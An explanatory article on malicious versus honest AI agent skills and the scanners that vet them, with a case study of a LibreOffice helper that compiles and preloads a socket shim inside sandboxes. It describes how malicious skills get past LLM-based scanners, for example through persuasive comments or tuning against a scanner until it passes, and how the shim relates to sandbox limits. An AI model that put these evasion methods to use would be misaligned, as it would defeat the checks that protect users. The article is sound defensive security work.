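# Telling malicious agent skills from honest workarounds when the skill's own explanation cannot be trusted

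## Agent skills, scanners and the question of intent

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular job, such as filling in a PDF form. The agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and call other programs on a computer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. On 18 December 2025 the company published the format as an open standard, so agents from other developers can load the same folders.

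A skill from a stranger is software from a stranger, and some skills steal passwords. Some honest skills also do things that look like malware, because the environment they run in blocks something they need. The author of either kind can add a comment saying that the suspicious part is there for a good reason.

### What a skill contains and what it can reach

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires this file to have a short header with a name and a description, followed by free text for the agent, with no restrictions on what that text contains. A skill can also include scripts, reference documents and templates. In the optional header field `compatibility`, the author can state what the skill needs, such as a particular product, system packages or network access. In another optional field, `allowed-tools`, the author lists tools the agent may use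 while the skill is active. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this field waives the permission prompt for the listed tools and leaves every other tool callable, according to Anthropic, so it restricts nothing despite its name.

At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) apiece. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the skill's SKILL.md file, and it opens other files only when the instructions point to them. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that the agent runs scripts through the command line and receives only their output, so the code never enters the text the model has in view. This saves tokens and time, but it also means that the agent normally won't have read a script before running it, so any inspection has to happen beforehand.

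A skill's script runs with the agent's privileges, which on a personal computer are usually the user's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically grants it full local user privileges with minimal scrutiny. A script bundled with a spreadsheet skill can therefore read the user's login keys unless the agent's environment prevents it.

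A skill's network access varies by product. On Anthropic's developer interface, skills run in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with no network access and no way to install packages at runtime. On claude.ai, network access depends on the settings. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the machine. An author who wants one skill to work in all these places may have to write code that works around a limit. Such code is an honest workaround, meaning unusual code whose real purpose is to get a legitimate task done despite a limit of the environment.

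### How hubs vet skills

Skill hubs, public sites where authors publish skills and users find and install them, grew quickly. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hub, SkillsMP, had indexed over four million skill files. Attackers were already using hubs by February 2026, when researchers uncovered ClawHavoc, a campaign that had distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, the hub for the OpenClaw agent.

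Several hubs responded with scanners. A scanner is a tool that inspects a skill and issues findings, a verdict or both. A finding is a single observation with a severity attached, for instance "reads an environment variable, medium". A verdict is the overall judgement on whether to install the skill. The scanners that Yang and colleagues examined judge a skill from its files, without running it, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to a language model:

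- Static scanners apply fixed rules. ClawHub's in-house engine matches each readable file against patterns for things like credential theft, then maps the matches to clean, suspicious or malicious. It takes about a twentieth of a second per skill. A rule can register that a pattern is present, and has no means of representing why.
- Hybrid scanners add a language model to the rules. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into one prompt, asks the model for findings and merges them with those from the rules. The model can add a finding or raise its severity but cannot remove one. In NVIDIA's skillspector, a model reviews the findings from the rules as well and discards those it cannot confirm, so a model that accepts an innocent explanation can clear something a rule had caught.
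- Agentic scanners let a model work through the folder with file-reading and search tools. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard collects context, compares the implementation with the description in SKILL.md, and then reviews its own candidate findings to weed out mistakes. The community tool skill-vetter is itself a skill, a checklist that a coding agent follows.

Scanner coverage is uneven across hubs. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP or skills.rest. The hub skills.sh, run by the web company Vercel, relies on outside services from Gen, Socket and Snyk, which don't disclose how they work. *The trust layer for the agentic era* (Corrons, 2026) announced Gen's part in February 2026.

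Platforms act on scan verdicts differently, but they tend to let users decide whether to trust a skill whose verdict falls between safe and malicious. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* describes hiding flagged skills from search results and showing a warning to anyone who opens the page directly. Under an earlier policy based on the malware-checking service VirusTotal, OpenClaw automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, blocked downloads of malicious ones, and left suspicious ones available with a warning. Anthropic runs its own scan for business customers, with the results pass, warn and fail. Its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* defines "warn" as a case the scan could not fully verify, and users can still use the skill after acknowledging a caution.

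Reviewers usually judge powerful code by comparing it with the skill's stated purpose. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the main question for ClawHub as coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and contents match what users would reasonably expect. Many useful tools need credentials or local commands, so the audit checks whether such authority is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". Its inputs include context supplied by the publisher. The checklist for human reviewers in Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* similarly includes verifying that a script's behaviour matches its stated purpose.

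Comparing a skill's description with its code can reveal problems. On 4 March 2026, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a skill suspicious, with high confidence, because its documents advertised VirusTotal integration and requested an access key while the bundled code ran only local pattern checks. The guidance was to ask the author to explain the mismatch. This is reasonable if the author was sloppy, but if the author is dishonest, the user can't trust the explanation. A dishonest author could also have avoided the mismatch by making the description fit the code.

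### Why the code may not settle it

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in June 2026, reports that the firm's researchers built overtly malicious skills and got them past every scanner they tried. While looking at popular skills, they also found that a legitimate LibreOffice helper in Anthropic's own document skills used a technique they considered about as suspicious as a skill can get. They concluded that unless a reviewer takes a skill at its "word", malicious quirks can be quite hard to tell from those that honest skills need to work around limits of their environment. Attackers can easily get past a reviewer who believes the stated explanation, but a reviewer who ignores it will block honest workarounds.

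Reading a skill's code can sometimes show that it is malicious. Liu and colleagues found a skill named math-calculator whose script opened a connection giving an outsider control of the user's machine. A calculator doesn't need such a connection in any environment. Intent is harder to judge when an honest author and an attacker would write exactly the same code.

A skill that changes the package registry, the server from which a developer's tools download software libraries, can be honest or malicious. Many companies run their own registry so that staff install only packages the company has checked, and a skill that sets up a new employee's laptop would legitimately add a configuration line pointing to that server. If a stranger publishes a skill with the same line on a public hub, every later installation on the user's machine goes to a server the stranger chose, which can return altered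 packages. The instruction is identical in both cases. The cases differ in who controls the server and whether the user works for the company that controls it, and the skill's folder contains neither fact.

Yang and colleagues found a malicious skill of roughly this kind in their tests. The scanner, skill-vetter, read the code correctly and noted that the changed registry could introduce tampered packages. But it misjudged the significance of the change and let the skill through, on the ground that a configuration change causes no direct harm.

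Smaller operations have the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues noted that a script reading environment variables (settings the operating system passes to programs, often including access keys) may be doing ordinary configuration or quietly collecting secrets. They concluded that static analysis alone could not reliably establish intent, and added runtime monitoring and manual review.

### Sorting skills by intent and harm

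"Malicious" and "dangerous" are different properties, but scanners often fail to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues classify skills separately by intent (whether someone designed the skill to compromise its user) and harm (whether its behaviour can cause damage, whatever the intent). The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Intent | Harmful behaviour | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
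| Malicious | To compromise the user | Present or absent | A photo resizer whose script sends the user's saved passwords to its author |
| Suspicious | Uncertain | Present or absent | A calendar skill with a block of scrambled code that its documentation never mentions |
| Risky | Legitimate | Present | A backup skill that passes file names to the command line unchecked, so that a hostile file name could trigger a command |
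| Benign | Legitimate | None identified | A skill that turns notes into slides and touches only the files the user names |

Harm affects the classification only once a reviewer has accepted that the intent is legitimate. A skill written to steal passwords is malicious even if its script crashes, while a well-meant skill with a severe security hole is only risky. An honest workaround can be benign or risky, depending on what else it makes possible. The classification therefore depends most on intent, which is the hardest property to determine from the files. This seems to be the right approach, but it makes labelling difficult.

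One dataset shows how hard it is to tell malicious skills from honest ones. Liu and colleagues ran suspect skills in isolated containers, had two researchers review the results independently, and confirmed 157 as malicious. The hubs removed all 157. Yang and colleagues then reviewed the same skills under their own scheme and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They reclassified 34 as benign and the other 28 as risky or suspicious. The teams used different criteria, so the disagreements aren't necessarily mistakes, but two groups of specialists with access to each skill's full contents still disagreed on about four in ten.

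### Weighing a piece of evidence

A reviewer who cannot observe intent directly can still ask how much a given observation should change the estimate. Bayes' theorem gives the answer in a convenient form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Write M for "the skill is malicious", H for "the skill is honest" (benign or risky) and E for the evidence. In full, the formula is:

P(M | E) / P(H | E) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | H)]

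"Suspicious" has no letter of its own, because it describes the reviewer's uncertainty. The author of a suspicious skill was either honest or not.

The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of malicious skills in the population being scanned. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the skill is malicious divided by its probability if the skill is honest. If malicious and honest authors would produce the evidence at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change the odds, however alarming it looks.

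Another community scanner, skillscan-security, has a rule that flags undeclared network access. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the rule flagged 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so a flag is only weak evidence that a skill is malicious.

A scanner's verdict is evidence of the same kind. A false positive is a benign skill that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a malicious skill that it passes. The likelihood ratio of a "block" verdict is the share of malicious skills the scanner blocks divided by the share of benign skills it blocks. The best-scoring scanner in the study by Yang and colleagues blocked 93.0% of malicious skills and 6.3% of benign ones, a ratio of about 15.

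How much a likelihood ratio of 15 matters depends on the base rate. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, or 0.16%, so the prior odds are about 1 to 626. Multiplying by 15 raises them to about 1 to 42, which means a skill blocked by that scanner would have a roughly 2% chance of being malicious.

That figure is rough. Liu and colleagues regard 157 as a lower bound, and if the true base rate were ten times higher, the figure would be about 19%. The base rate also differs between hubs (0.08% on skills.rest and 0.19% on SkillsMP in their January 2026 snapshot), and a single actor produced more than half of the confirmed cases, so one attacker can change the rate substantially.

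This formula is easy to misuse in two ways. The first is to multiply ratios from evidence that isn't independent. If two scanners both rely on the same reassuring comment, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The second is to look only at malicious skills. Liu and colleagues found that 58 of their 157 malicious skills both collected credentials and sent data to outside servers, more than chance would predict, and they treat the combination as a signal of intent. They may be right, but they calculated the association only among malicious skills, and a likelihood ratio also needs the rate among honest skills, where the combination is not unusual. For example, Yang and colleagues describe a phone-call skill that a scanner blocked for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal way to log in.

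The same test applies to the skill's stated explanation. An honest author has good reason to explain a strange workaround in a comment, but an attacker has at least as much reason to write one and can do so easily. If both do so about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a reviewer should neither clear nor condemn the skill because of the comment. A comment that names a specific restriction is a little more useful, since the reviewer can check whether the environment really imposes it. But an attacker can also name a real restriction, so even when the comment is true, the code may do more than that restriction requires.

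## A case report: the LibreOffice helper in Anthropic's document skills

The honest helper that Trail of Bits came across is `soffice.py`, a Python script that Anthropic includes in its skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The script starts LibreOffice, a free office suite, to convert documents between formats. The SKILL.md file in Anthropic's *DOCX creation, editing, and analysis* skill gives the agent a command that runs the script, to use when a user supplies a file in the old .doc format.

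The script is short enough for a person to read in full. Tessl's *gyan/pptx*, a copy of the PowerPoint skill on a third-party registry, contains the version from March 2026. That version of the script has fewer than 200 lines, and more than half of them are C code stored as text inside the Python file. Its opening comment matches the one that Trail of Bits quoted from Anthropic's own skills.

### From a refused socket to a loaded library

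Programs on the same machine often exchange data through AF_UNIX sockets, also known as Unix sockets. A program that offers a service creates such a socket, usually gives it a name in the file system, and waits for other programs to connect. Some sandboxes refuse to create these sockets, and the comment at the top of `soffice.py` gives that as the reason for the script. It works in five steps:

1. The script copies the current environment variables and adds a setting that lets LibreOffice run without a display.
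2. It tries to create an AF_UNIX socket and closes it again at once. If this works, the script starts LibreOffice in the ordinary way and skips the remaining steps.
3. If the operating system refuses, the script looks in the temporary directory for a file named `lo_socket_shim.so`. If it finds one, it goes straight to step 5.
4. Otherwise it writes the embedded C code to a temporary file, compiles that into a library under the name from step 3, and deletes the temporary file.
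5. It sets LD_PRELOAD to the library's location and starts LibreOffice.

LD_PRELOAD is a Linux setting that loads a chosen library into a program before the program's usual ones. If the library contains a function with the same name as a system function, the program calls the library's version instead. Programmers call a small piece of code that sits between a program and the system in this way a shim. This one replaces four functions:

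| Function | Normal behaviour | Behaviour in the shim when AF_UNIX sockets are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` | Creates a socket | Tries the real function first; when that fails, calls `socketpair` and returns one end of the pair |
| `listen` | Makes a socket ready for incoming connections | Notes the socket's number and reports success without making it ready |
| `accept` | Waits for a connection and hands it over | Waits until LibreOffice closes the socket, then reports an aborted connection |
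| `close` | Closes a socket or file | Ends the wait in `accept` and closes the pair; if this was the listening socket, ends LibreOffice too |

The system function `socketpair` creates two sockets that are connected to each other and have no name that another program could look up. A sandbox can block `socket` and still allow `socketpair`, because they are separate requests to the operating system. The fallback gives LibreOffice a real socket of the kind it requested, so later steps such as setting socket options can succeed. They would fail if the shim returned a made-up number. If the sandbox also blocks `socketpair`, the shim returns an error and doesn't help LibreOffice.

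No connection ever arrives on this socket, so the design makes sense only if LibreOffice requires a listening socket but can finish a conversion without anything connecting to it. That would fit a channel that a second launch of LibreOffice uses to pass its files to the first, since a single conversion doesn't need that channel.

When LibreOffice closes the listening socket, the shim stops the whole process with exit code 0, which conventionally means success, regardless of what happened to the document. This is too crude for a robust tool, but it isn't a sign of bad intent.

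### What looks like malware, and what is missing

A reviewer who found this script on a stranger's page would have several reasons to worry. It tests its environment and behaves differently depending on the result, as malware does to avoid running under observation. It compiles native code on the user's machine, so a scanner that inspects the skill's folder won't find the finished library. It then deletes the C file, injects the library into another program, and takes over functions that handle connections. VirusTotal's *Docx Anthropic* (2026), a report on a copy of the skill, described preloading combined with runtime compilation as a classic indicator of possible evasion or interception, though it found no evidence of intentional data theft or remote control.

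All of this has ordinary explanations. The test in step 2 keeps the script from using the shim where it isn't needed. Compiled libraries work only on the type of processor they were built for, so it is practical to supply the C code and compile it on the spot. This also lets a reviewer read the code, which a ready-made binary would not. Deleting the temporary C file hides nothing, because the same text is still in `soffice.py`.

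What the code lacks is more useful than these explanations. It contains no outside address, and the shim passes every request for an internet socket to the real function. The shim does not replace the functions that read, write, send or receive data, so the contents of the user's document never pass through it. The Python part copies all the environment variables, which a simple rule could reasonably flag, but it gives the copy only to LibreOffice, which would have inherited the same variables anyway. The script changes no startup file, so LD_PRELOAD affects only LibreOffice and whatever LibreOffice starts. When AF_UNIX sockets work, the script does not compile or load anything.

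A reviewer can confirm each of these absences from the code without trusting the comment. But this covers only the library that the script compiles itself. If a file with the right name already exists, the script loads that file instead, and the reviewer can't tell from the skill's folder what it contains.

### Whether the shim defeats the block

Blocking AF_UNIX sockets in a sandbox makes sense because some very powerful services listen on them. Anthropic gives the example of `/var/run/docker.sock`, the socket that controls the container software Docker. A sandboxed program that can use it effectively has access to the host machine. If `soffice.py` restored this kind of access, it would be a sandbox escape despite its honest purpose.

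The shim does not restore it. It runs inside the LibreOffice process, so the operating system applies the same restrictions to it as to the rest of that process. When the shim calls the real `socket` function, it gets the same refusal LibreOffice would have. It can only make other requests that the sandbox already allows, and any program in the sandbox could make those without a shim. For stream sockets, the kind the script tests for, the two ends of a pair are connected only to each other, so LibreOffice can't use its end to reach Docker. Other programs can't connect to LibreOffice either, because the shim never asks the operating system to listen.

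This suggests that a workaround defeats a restriction only if it lets the program do what the restriction was meant to prevent. By that standard, `soffice.py` stays within the block. VirusTotal's description of the code as apparently designed "to bypass sandbox restrictions" is fair in that the code gets LibreOffice to run, but the code does not gain the access that the sandbox withholds.

Developers of other tools with the same problem chose remedies that look more respectable but grant more access. Nx, a build tool whose background process relies on AF_UNIX sockets, fails in Claude Code's sandbox. On its help page, its developers recommend turning on `allowAllUnixSockets`, which, according to Anthropic, opens every Unix socket to sandboxed commands. Users can also exclude a tool from the sandbox, which lets it run with their full access. The developers of OpenAI's coding agent Codex changed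 its sandbox to allow both AF_UNIX sockets and `socketpair`, in an August 2025 change recorded in *linux sandbox*. Blocking them had stopped a code checker for the Rust language from working.

The shim grants less than any of these, but nobody asks the user about it. Someone who follows Nx's advice knows they are loosening a sandbox and can decline, while the user of a document skill probably never learns that it compiled a library and loaded it into LibreOffice. A reviewer could reasonably consider the helper harmless and still want it disclosed. ClawHub's *Docx* (2026), a scan of another copy, recommended declaring the need for a compiler and LD_PRELOAD in the skill's metadata.

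### Checking the stated reason

The first part of the comment's claim, that some environments block AF_UNIX sockets, is easy to confirm. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described an optional Claude Code filter that adds this block using seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a program can make to the operating system. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting*, a source outside Anthropic, says that recent Claude Code builds on Linux reject the creation of an AF_UNIX socket before checking any file path. `soffice.py` tests for this failure.

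The sources differ on how common the block is. Nx describes it as the sandbox's default behaviour, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and the filter is an optional component on Linux. Either way, a skill meant for many machines may run on some where AF_UNIX sockets are unavailable.

The evidence for the second part, that LibreOffice needs such a socket, is the helper's own code. This is some evidence, since it would be odd to write a hundred lines of C for a problem that didn't exist. But it's a little circular to support a comment with code by the same author. Running a conversion with and without the shim, in a sandbox that blocks such sockets, would be a much better check.

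It is also unclear which environment the author had in mind. Trail of Bits wrote that the script is "most likely" there for the sandbox of the hosted claude.ai service. The skills do run in that service. The programmer Simon Willison found them in a folder inside claude.ai's container, and Anthropic notes in the skills' public repository that they power Claude's document features. But neither fact shows that claude.ai blocks AF_UNIX sockets.

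The available evidence about the hosted sandboxes doesn't settle it either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes claude.ai as running code in a container under gVisor, which handles programs' system calls itself instead of passing them on to the host. gVisor doesn't necessarily block AF_UNIX sockets. In *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox*, an outside investigator, cw00h (2025), found no seccomp profile in the related sandbox for Claude Code on the web and guessed that gVisor was doing the filtering. So at least one hosted sandbox apparently lacked the mechanism that blocks these sockets on users' own machines, though gVisor could be configured to block them too.

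The comment gives "sandboxed VMs" as its example, meaning virtual machines, or complete simulated computers. Among Anthropic's products, Claude Cowork fits that description best, since this desktop agent for general office work executes code inside a full virtual machine. Trail of Bits may still be right, because people use the term loosely, and which product prompted the workaround hardly matters for the user's safety. But even with a well-known author and a lot of public documentation, an outsider can confirm only that the restriction exists somewhere. That it was the author's actual reason remains an inference, and an outsider would have far less evidence about an unknown author on a public hub.

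### A real flaw in honest code

The helper has a security hole unrelated to the shim's purpose. In step 3, the script accepts any file named `lo_socket_shim.so` without checking who created it or what it contains. Anyone who puts a library with that name in the temporary directory first can run their own code inside LibreOffice with the user's privileges. Trail of Bits warned of this, and ClawHub's scan of the copy flagged it with high confidence.

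How bad this flaw is depends on where the script runs. It exists only where AF_UNIX sockets are blocked, because otherwise the script never looks for the file. In a container that serves one user and disappears after the session, an attacker who can already run commands gains little, but one who can write a file but not execute it could use the helper to run it. On a server where several people share a temporary directory, one user could run code as another. That is considerably worse, though ordinary shared servers are less likely to block these sockets.

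Claude Code's sandbox reduces the danger somewhat. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, it gives sandboxed commands a separate temporary directory for each user by default. Python's temporary-file functions use that directory, so another person on the same machine shouldn't normally be able to plant the library, but an earlier command run for the same user still could.

ClawHub's scan recommended a simple fix, which is to use a private directory with restrictive permissions for each run and either verify the library or overwrite it. The private directory matters more, because the temporary C file also has a predictable name and someone could tamper with it before compilation. The drawback is that the script would have to compile about a hundred lines of C on each run, which is presumably why it reuses the compiled library now.

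The hole seems much more likely to be the result of carelessness than a deliberate back door. The same scan found the same pattern in a neighbouring script, which accepts all the tracked changes in a Word document. That script runs a macro (a small program inside LibreOffice) from a fixed temporary location, and trusts any existing macro file that contains the expected function name.

Developers of established software make similar mistakes, so preloading a library from an unsafe place does not require a hidden motive. An August 2026 message on Openwall, a site that publishes security mailing lists, describes an example in `stdbuf`, a standard command that uses LD_PRELOAD to change how another program buffers its output (Openwall, 2026). The GNU version installs its library in a fixed place with proper permissions. The version from uutils, a separate implementation of the same commands, writes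 the library to a temporary directory and leaves it there. In the demonstration, any user could overwrite that library, but the usual permission mask was switched off, so an ordinary system may be less exposed.

None of this is proof, since the same line of code can be a deliberate hole or an accidental one. A malicious author could more easily have put hostile code directly into the C text, but someone would have been more likely to notice it. Malice is implausible mainly because Anthropic would be attacking its own customers, partly inside its own sandboxes. That argument depends on knowing the author, so it can't be used for a stranger's skill. The helper counts as risky under the classification by intent and harm.

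Anthropic appears to have kept the design. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *docx* (2026), a 7 November 2026 audit of Anthropic's Word skill, describes the same runtime compilation, use of LD_PRELOAD and file name in `/tmp`. The audit mentions the predictable path as a minor concern but not whether the script now checks an existing file before loading it. Trail of Bits' description from June is therefore the latest clear evidence that Anthropic's own skills reused an existing file without checking it.

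### How Cisco's scanner rated the helper

Trail of Bits also ran Cisco's skill-scanner on the helper, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The model rated the preloading LOW, and one of the scanner's pattern rules rated it MEDIUM. Trail of Bits took the LOW rating as a sign that the embedded explanation had convinced the model.

That may well be what happened, but the test can't establish it. LOW is also a defensible rating on the merits, because the C code, read without the comment, is a legitimate tool with a security hole. The model might have reached that rating by analysing the code, or by recognising a well-known Anthropic skill. Trail of Bits report no run with the comment removed, and none with harmful C code under the same comment. Those two variations would show whether the rating depended on the comment or on the code.

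More worryingly, when Trail of Bits ran the same scanner with the same model on a skill it had built to be malicious, the scanner reported three findings, all LOW, and marked the skill safe. A user who ranked the two skills by their most severe finding would have judged the honest helper more dangerous. Trail of Bits had spent several hours adjusting the malicious skill against this scanner, so it isn't typical, but real attackers can make the same effort and honest authors have no reason to.

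The helper proves that honest code can compile a library at runtime and inject it into another program, so a reviewer can't treat that combination as conclusive evidence of malice. In the likelihood ratio, the probability of this evidence given an honest skill is above zero, but a single case can't establish how far above. Trail of Bits noticed the script because it looked strange, so the case doesn't show how many other honest authors do the same. Copies of Anthropic's skills make that probability harder to estimate, because each one will trigger the same rules on a public hub although all of them go back to one decision by one author.

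## What deployed scanners said about copies of the same helper

Many developers keep copies of Anthropic's document skills in their own public repositories. Hubs scan each copy separately and publish the results, so anyone can see how several scanners rated what appears to be the same LibreOffice helper. The verdicts range from safe to high risk.

On skills.sh, Gen Agent Trust Hub gives each skill an overall risk level, and the site shows SAFE as a pass, MEDIUM as a warning and HIGH as a fail. ClawHub shows results from several scanners side by side. Most rows in the table below are about the Word skill, but Gen Agent Trust Hub's *pptx* (2026) covers Anthropic's PowerPoint skill, and Gen Agent Trust Hub's *xlsx* (2026) covers a third party's copy of the Excel skill. Both include the same script as the Word skill. The last column records whether the scanner, when discussing the shim, repeated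 the stated explanation that some environments block AF_UNIX sockets.

| Publisher or listing | Date (2026) | Scanner | Verdict | Reason given about the shim | Explanation repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| koolamusic, Word | 15 Feb | Gen Agent Trust Hub | HIGH | Pattern typically associated with evasion | Yes |
| Anthropic, PowerPoint | 17 Feb | Gen Agent Trust Hub | SAFE | High-risk, but core to the skill's main purpose | Yes |
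| jackiexiao, Word | 20 Feb, 06:05 | Gen Agent Trust Hub | HIGH | Injection is common in exploitation | No |
| jackiexiao, Word | 20 Feb, 07:12 | Gen Agent Trust Hub | MEDIUM | Necessary workaround, under the "primary purpose rule" | Yes |
| jackiexiao, Word | 20 Feb, 18:26 | Gen Agent Trust Hub | HIGH | "Process hijacking" | No |
| l-yifan, Excel | 24 Feb | Gen Agent Trust Hub | HIGH | Library hijacks system calls | No |
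| Another third party, Word | 24 Mar | Gen Agent Trust Hub | SAFE | Necessary in some sandboxes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Word | 7 Nov | Gen Agent Trust Hub | SAFE | Serves a functional purpose, but users should know about it | Yes |
| "Docx Anthropic" on ClawHub | 30 Apr | ClawHub's static analysis | Nothing suspicious | None | No |
| "Docx Anthropic" on ClawHub | 1 May | ClawScan | Pass | Fits the purpose, and the source code is included | Yes |
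| "Docx Anthropic" on ClawHub | 11 May | VirusTotal | Pass | High-risk technique, no evidence of data theft | Yes |
| "Docx Anthropic" on ClawHub | May | SkillSpector | 11 findings, 2 of them High | Unrelated to normal work on Word documents | No |
| "Docx" on ClawHub | 8 Mar | ClawScan | Suspicious | Compiler and other tools not declared | No |
| "Docx" on ClawHub | June | SkillSpector | 5 findings, all Medium | Far beyond normal document handling | No |

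### Three verdicts in one day

The three jackiexiao rows are the most useful because they share a publisher and a date. Gen rated one copy HIGH in the early morning, another MEDIUM about an hour later, and a third HIGH that evening. All three reports describe the same LibreOffice helper and the same scripts for accepting tracked changes and for comparing document versions.

In the MEDIUM report, Gen Agent Trust Hub first classed the compilation and injection as HIGH, then lowered the finding to MEDIUM "per the primary purpose rule", because it considered the shim a necessary workaround for sandboxed environments. Gen's scanner is closed, so outsiders can't read the rule, but its report on Anthropic's PowerPoint skill uses almost the same reasoning. The scanner apparently lowers the severity of a behaviour that the skill needs for its main job.

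Some rule of this kind is sensible, because without one a scanner would penalise every document skill that starts LibreOffice from the command line. But applying the rule requires the scanner to decide what the skill needs. A document skill needs a program that can convert documents. Whether LibreOffice needs this particular shim depends on how the user's sandbox behaves, which a scan of the skill's files can't establish. The scanner must have either inferred the need from the code, which tests for a blocked socket first, or taken it from the comment. A malicious document skill with a plausible comment could qualify for the same reduction.

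The rule had no visible effect on the other two copies, and neither of those reports mentions sandboxes. A scanner update probably didn't cause the difference, since Gen would have had to make the change and undo it within half a day. The copies may have differed in a way the reports don't show.

The difference in verdicts may also have been chance, because LLM scanners often reach different verdicts on identical files. Yang and colleagues ran four of them three times each with the same model and settings. On skills from the disputed set that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious, Cisco's skill-scanner changed its verdict between runs for 16.3%, skill-vetter for 33.3%, SkillSpector for 57.4% and AI-Infra-Guard for 64.3%. All four were more consistent on the other six datasets, but the helper is probably more like the skills in the disputed set, since it is honest code that looks malicious.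 Yang and colleagues couldn't examine Gen's scanner, so its consistency is unknown, but two HIGH verdicts and one MEDIUM would not be unusual for a scanner like the four they tested.

### What weight the explanation got

Gen Agent Trust Hub gave 3 SAFE, 14 MEDIUM and 7 HIGH verdicts in the 24 public reports that describe the shim, dated from February to November 2026. All 3 SAFE reports repeat the sandbox explanation in their remarks on the shim, as do at least 10 of the 14 MEDIUM reports but only 1 of the 7 HIGH reports.

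The reports can't establish that the scanner gave a milder rating because it treated the comment as true. If the copies are what they appear to be, they all contained the comment, so its presence can't explain why the verdicts differ. The model might also have reached a rating first, then mentioned the comment's explanation only if it supported that rating.

Gen Agent Trust Hub repeated the skill's explanation in three reports but gave a different verdict in each. In the report on koolamusic's copy, it acknowledged the intended purpose but kept the HIGH rating. In its April report on another copy, it noted that the author documents the behaviour as a workaround, still called the behaviour high-risk, and rated the copy MEDIUM. In the SAFE report from 24 March, it described the shim as necessary for LibreOffice in certain sandboxes, with no sign that it had checked this.

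ClawHub's scanners gave conflicting results on whether the shim belongs in a document skill. For "Docx Anthropic", ClawScan classified the code as aligned with the skill's purpose, while SkillSpector flagged it as unrelated to normal Word work and rated it High with 98% confidence. For "Docx", SkillSpector rated the shim Medium, also with 98% confidence. SkillSpector's other High finding on "Docx Anthropic" was partly that the scripts accept PowerPoint and Excel files, while the description covers only Word. This mismatch has an ordinary explanation, since Anthropic uses the helper in its skills for all three file types.

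All 65 antivirus engines that VirusTotal consulted found both ClawHub copies clean. Such engines mostly recognise known malware, so a new malicious shim could also have passed.

In March, ClawScan mainly flagged inadequate disclosure. The metadata of "Docx" listed no required programs, although the code uses LibreOffice, a C compiler and several others. ClawScan advised users to ask the publisher why the runtime compilation is necessary. That is unlikely to help much, because the script's opening comment already gives a reason, and someone who re-uploads Anthropic's code may know nothing about it beyond that comment.

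### How far the copies match, and what else differed

The evidence that the copies contain the same helper is good but incomplete. Gen's reports on different publishers name the same file (`scripts/office/soffice.py`), the same variable for the C code (`_SHIM_SOURCE`) and the same compiled library (`lo_socket_shim.so`). SkillSpector's findings on the two ClawHub copies quote identical lines, including the complete compiler command. But a publisher could keep all of this and still change the C code. Matching hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's exact contents, would show that the files are identical, but the reports give only names and short quotations.

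A skill's name is an even worse guide. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated lanej's "docx" SAFE on 28 March, but that copy has a different folder layout and its packing script calls LibreOffice directly, so it looks like another version of the skill, perhaps one without the shim. Snyk rated the same copy MEDIUM that day because its instructions install system packages with administrator rights. Socket's *docx-processing-anthropic* (2026) reports a high-severity malware alert on another re-upload because of installation instructions in SKILL.md. Anyone who collected verdicts by skill name would count all three as verdicts on the helper.

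Even when the script matches, the overall verdict covers the whole folder. Koolamusic's copy had a second HIGH finding, for processing untrusted documents without telling the agent to treat their text as data. The Excel copy installs a lasting macro in the user's LibreOffice settings. By November, Anthropic's Word skill checked archives as it unpacked them, to stop a crafted file from writing outside the intended folder. Gen's February reports don't mention that protection. Any of these differences could have changed the overall verdict, even if the scanner judged the shim the same way each time.

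The scanners also changed. Gen's reports attach a severity to each finding up to 20 February, but not from 24 February onwards. Its scanner gave 5 HIGH verdicts out of 9 in February and 2 out of 15 after that, which is consistent with Gen having made it more lenient. But it rated one copy MEDIUM on 11 March and another HIGH the next day, and gave another HIGH on 15 May, so an update can't explain all the differences between verdicts.

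ClawScan used a small model, GPT-5-mini, for its "suspicious" verdict in March. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports that 99.6% of the hub's current verdicts as of 31 May came from the larger GPT-5.5. The milder assessment of "Docx" in June may therefore be due more to a better model than to any change in the skill.

The publisher's identity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated both of Anthropic's own skills SAFE, and its PowerPoint verdict dates from the same week as several HIGH verdicts on copies. The PowerPoint report rated the shim MEDIUM but the whole skill SAFE. Two days later, Gen rated both the shim and the whole skill MEDIUM in involvex's copy of the Word skill. That would fit a scanner that treats Anthropic's skills more leniently. But third parties also got SAFE verdicts, in March and again on 7 October, when Gen passed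 a copy from carlheath that includes a script with the same name as the shim. These rows are not enough to tell whether the differences are due to the publisher's identity or to chance.

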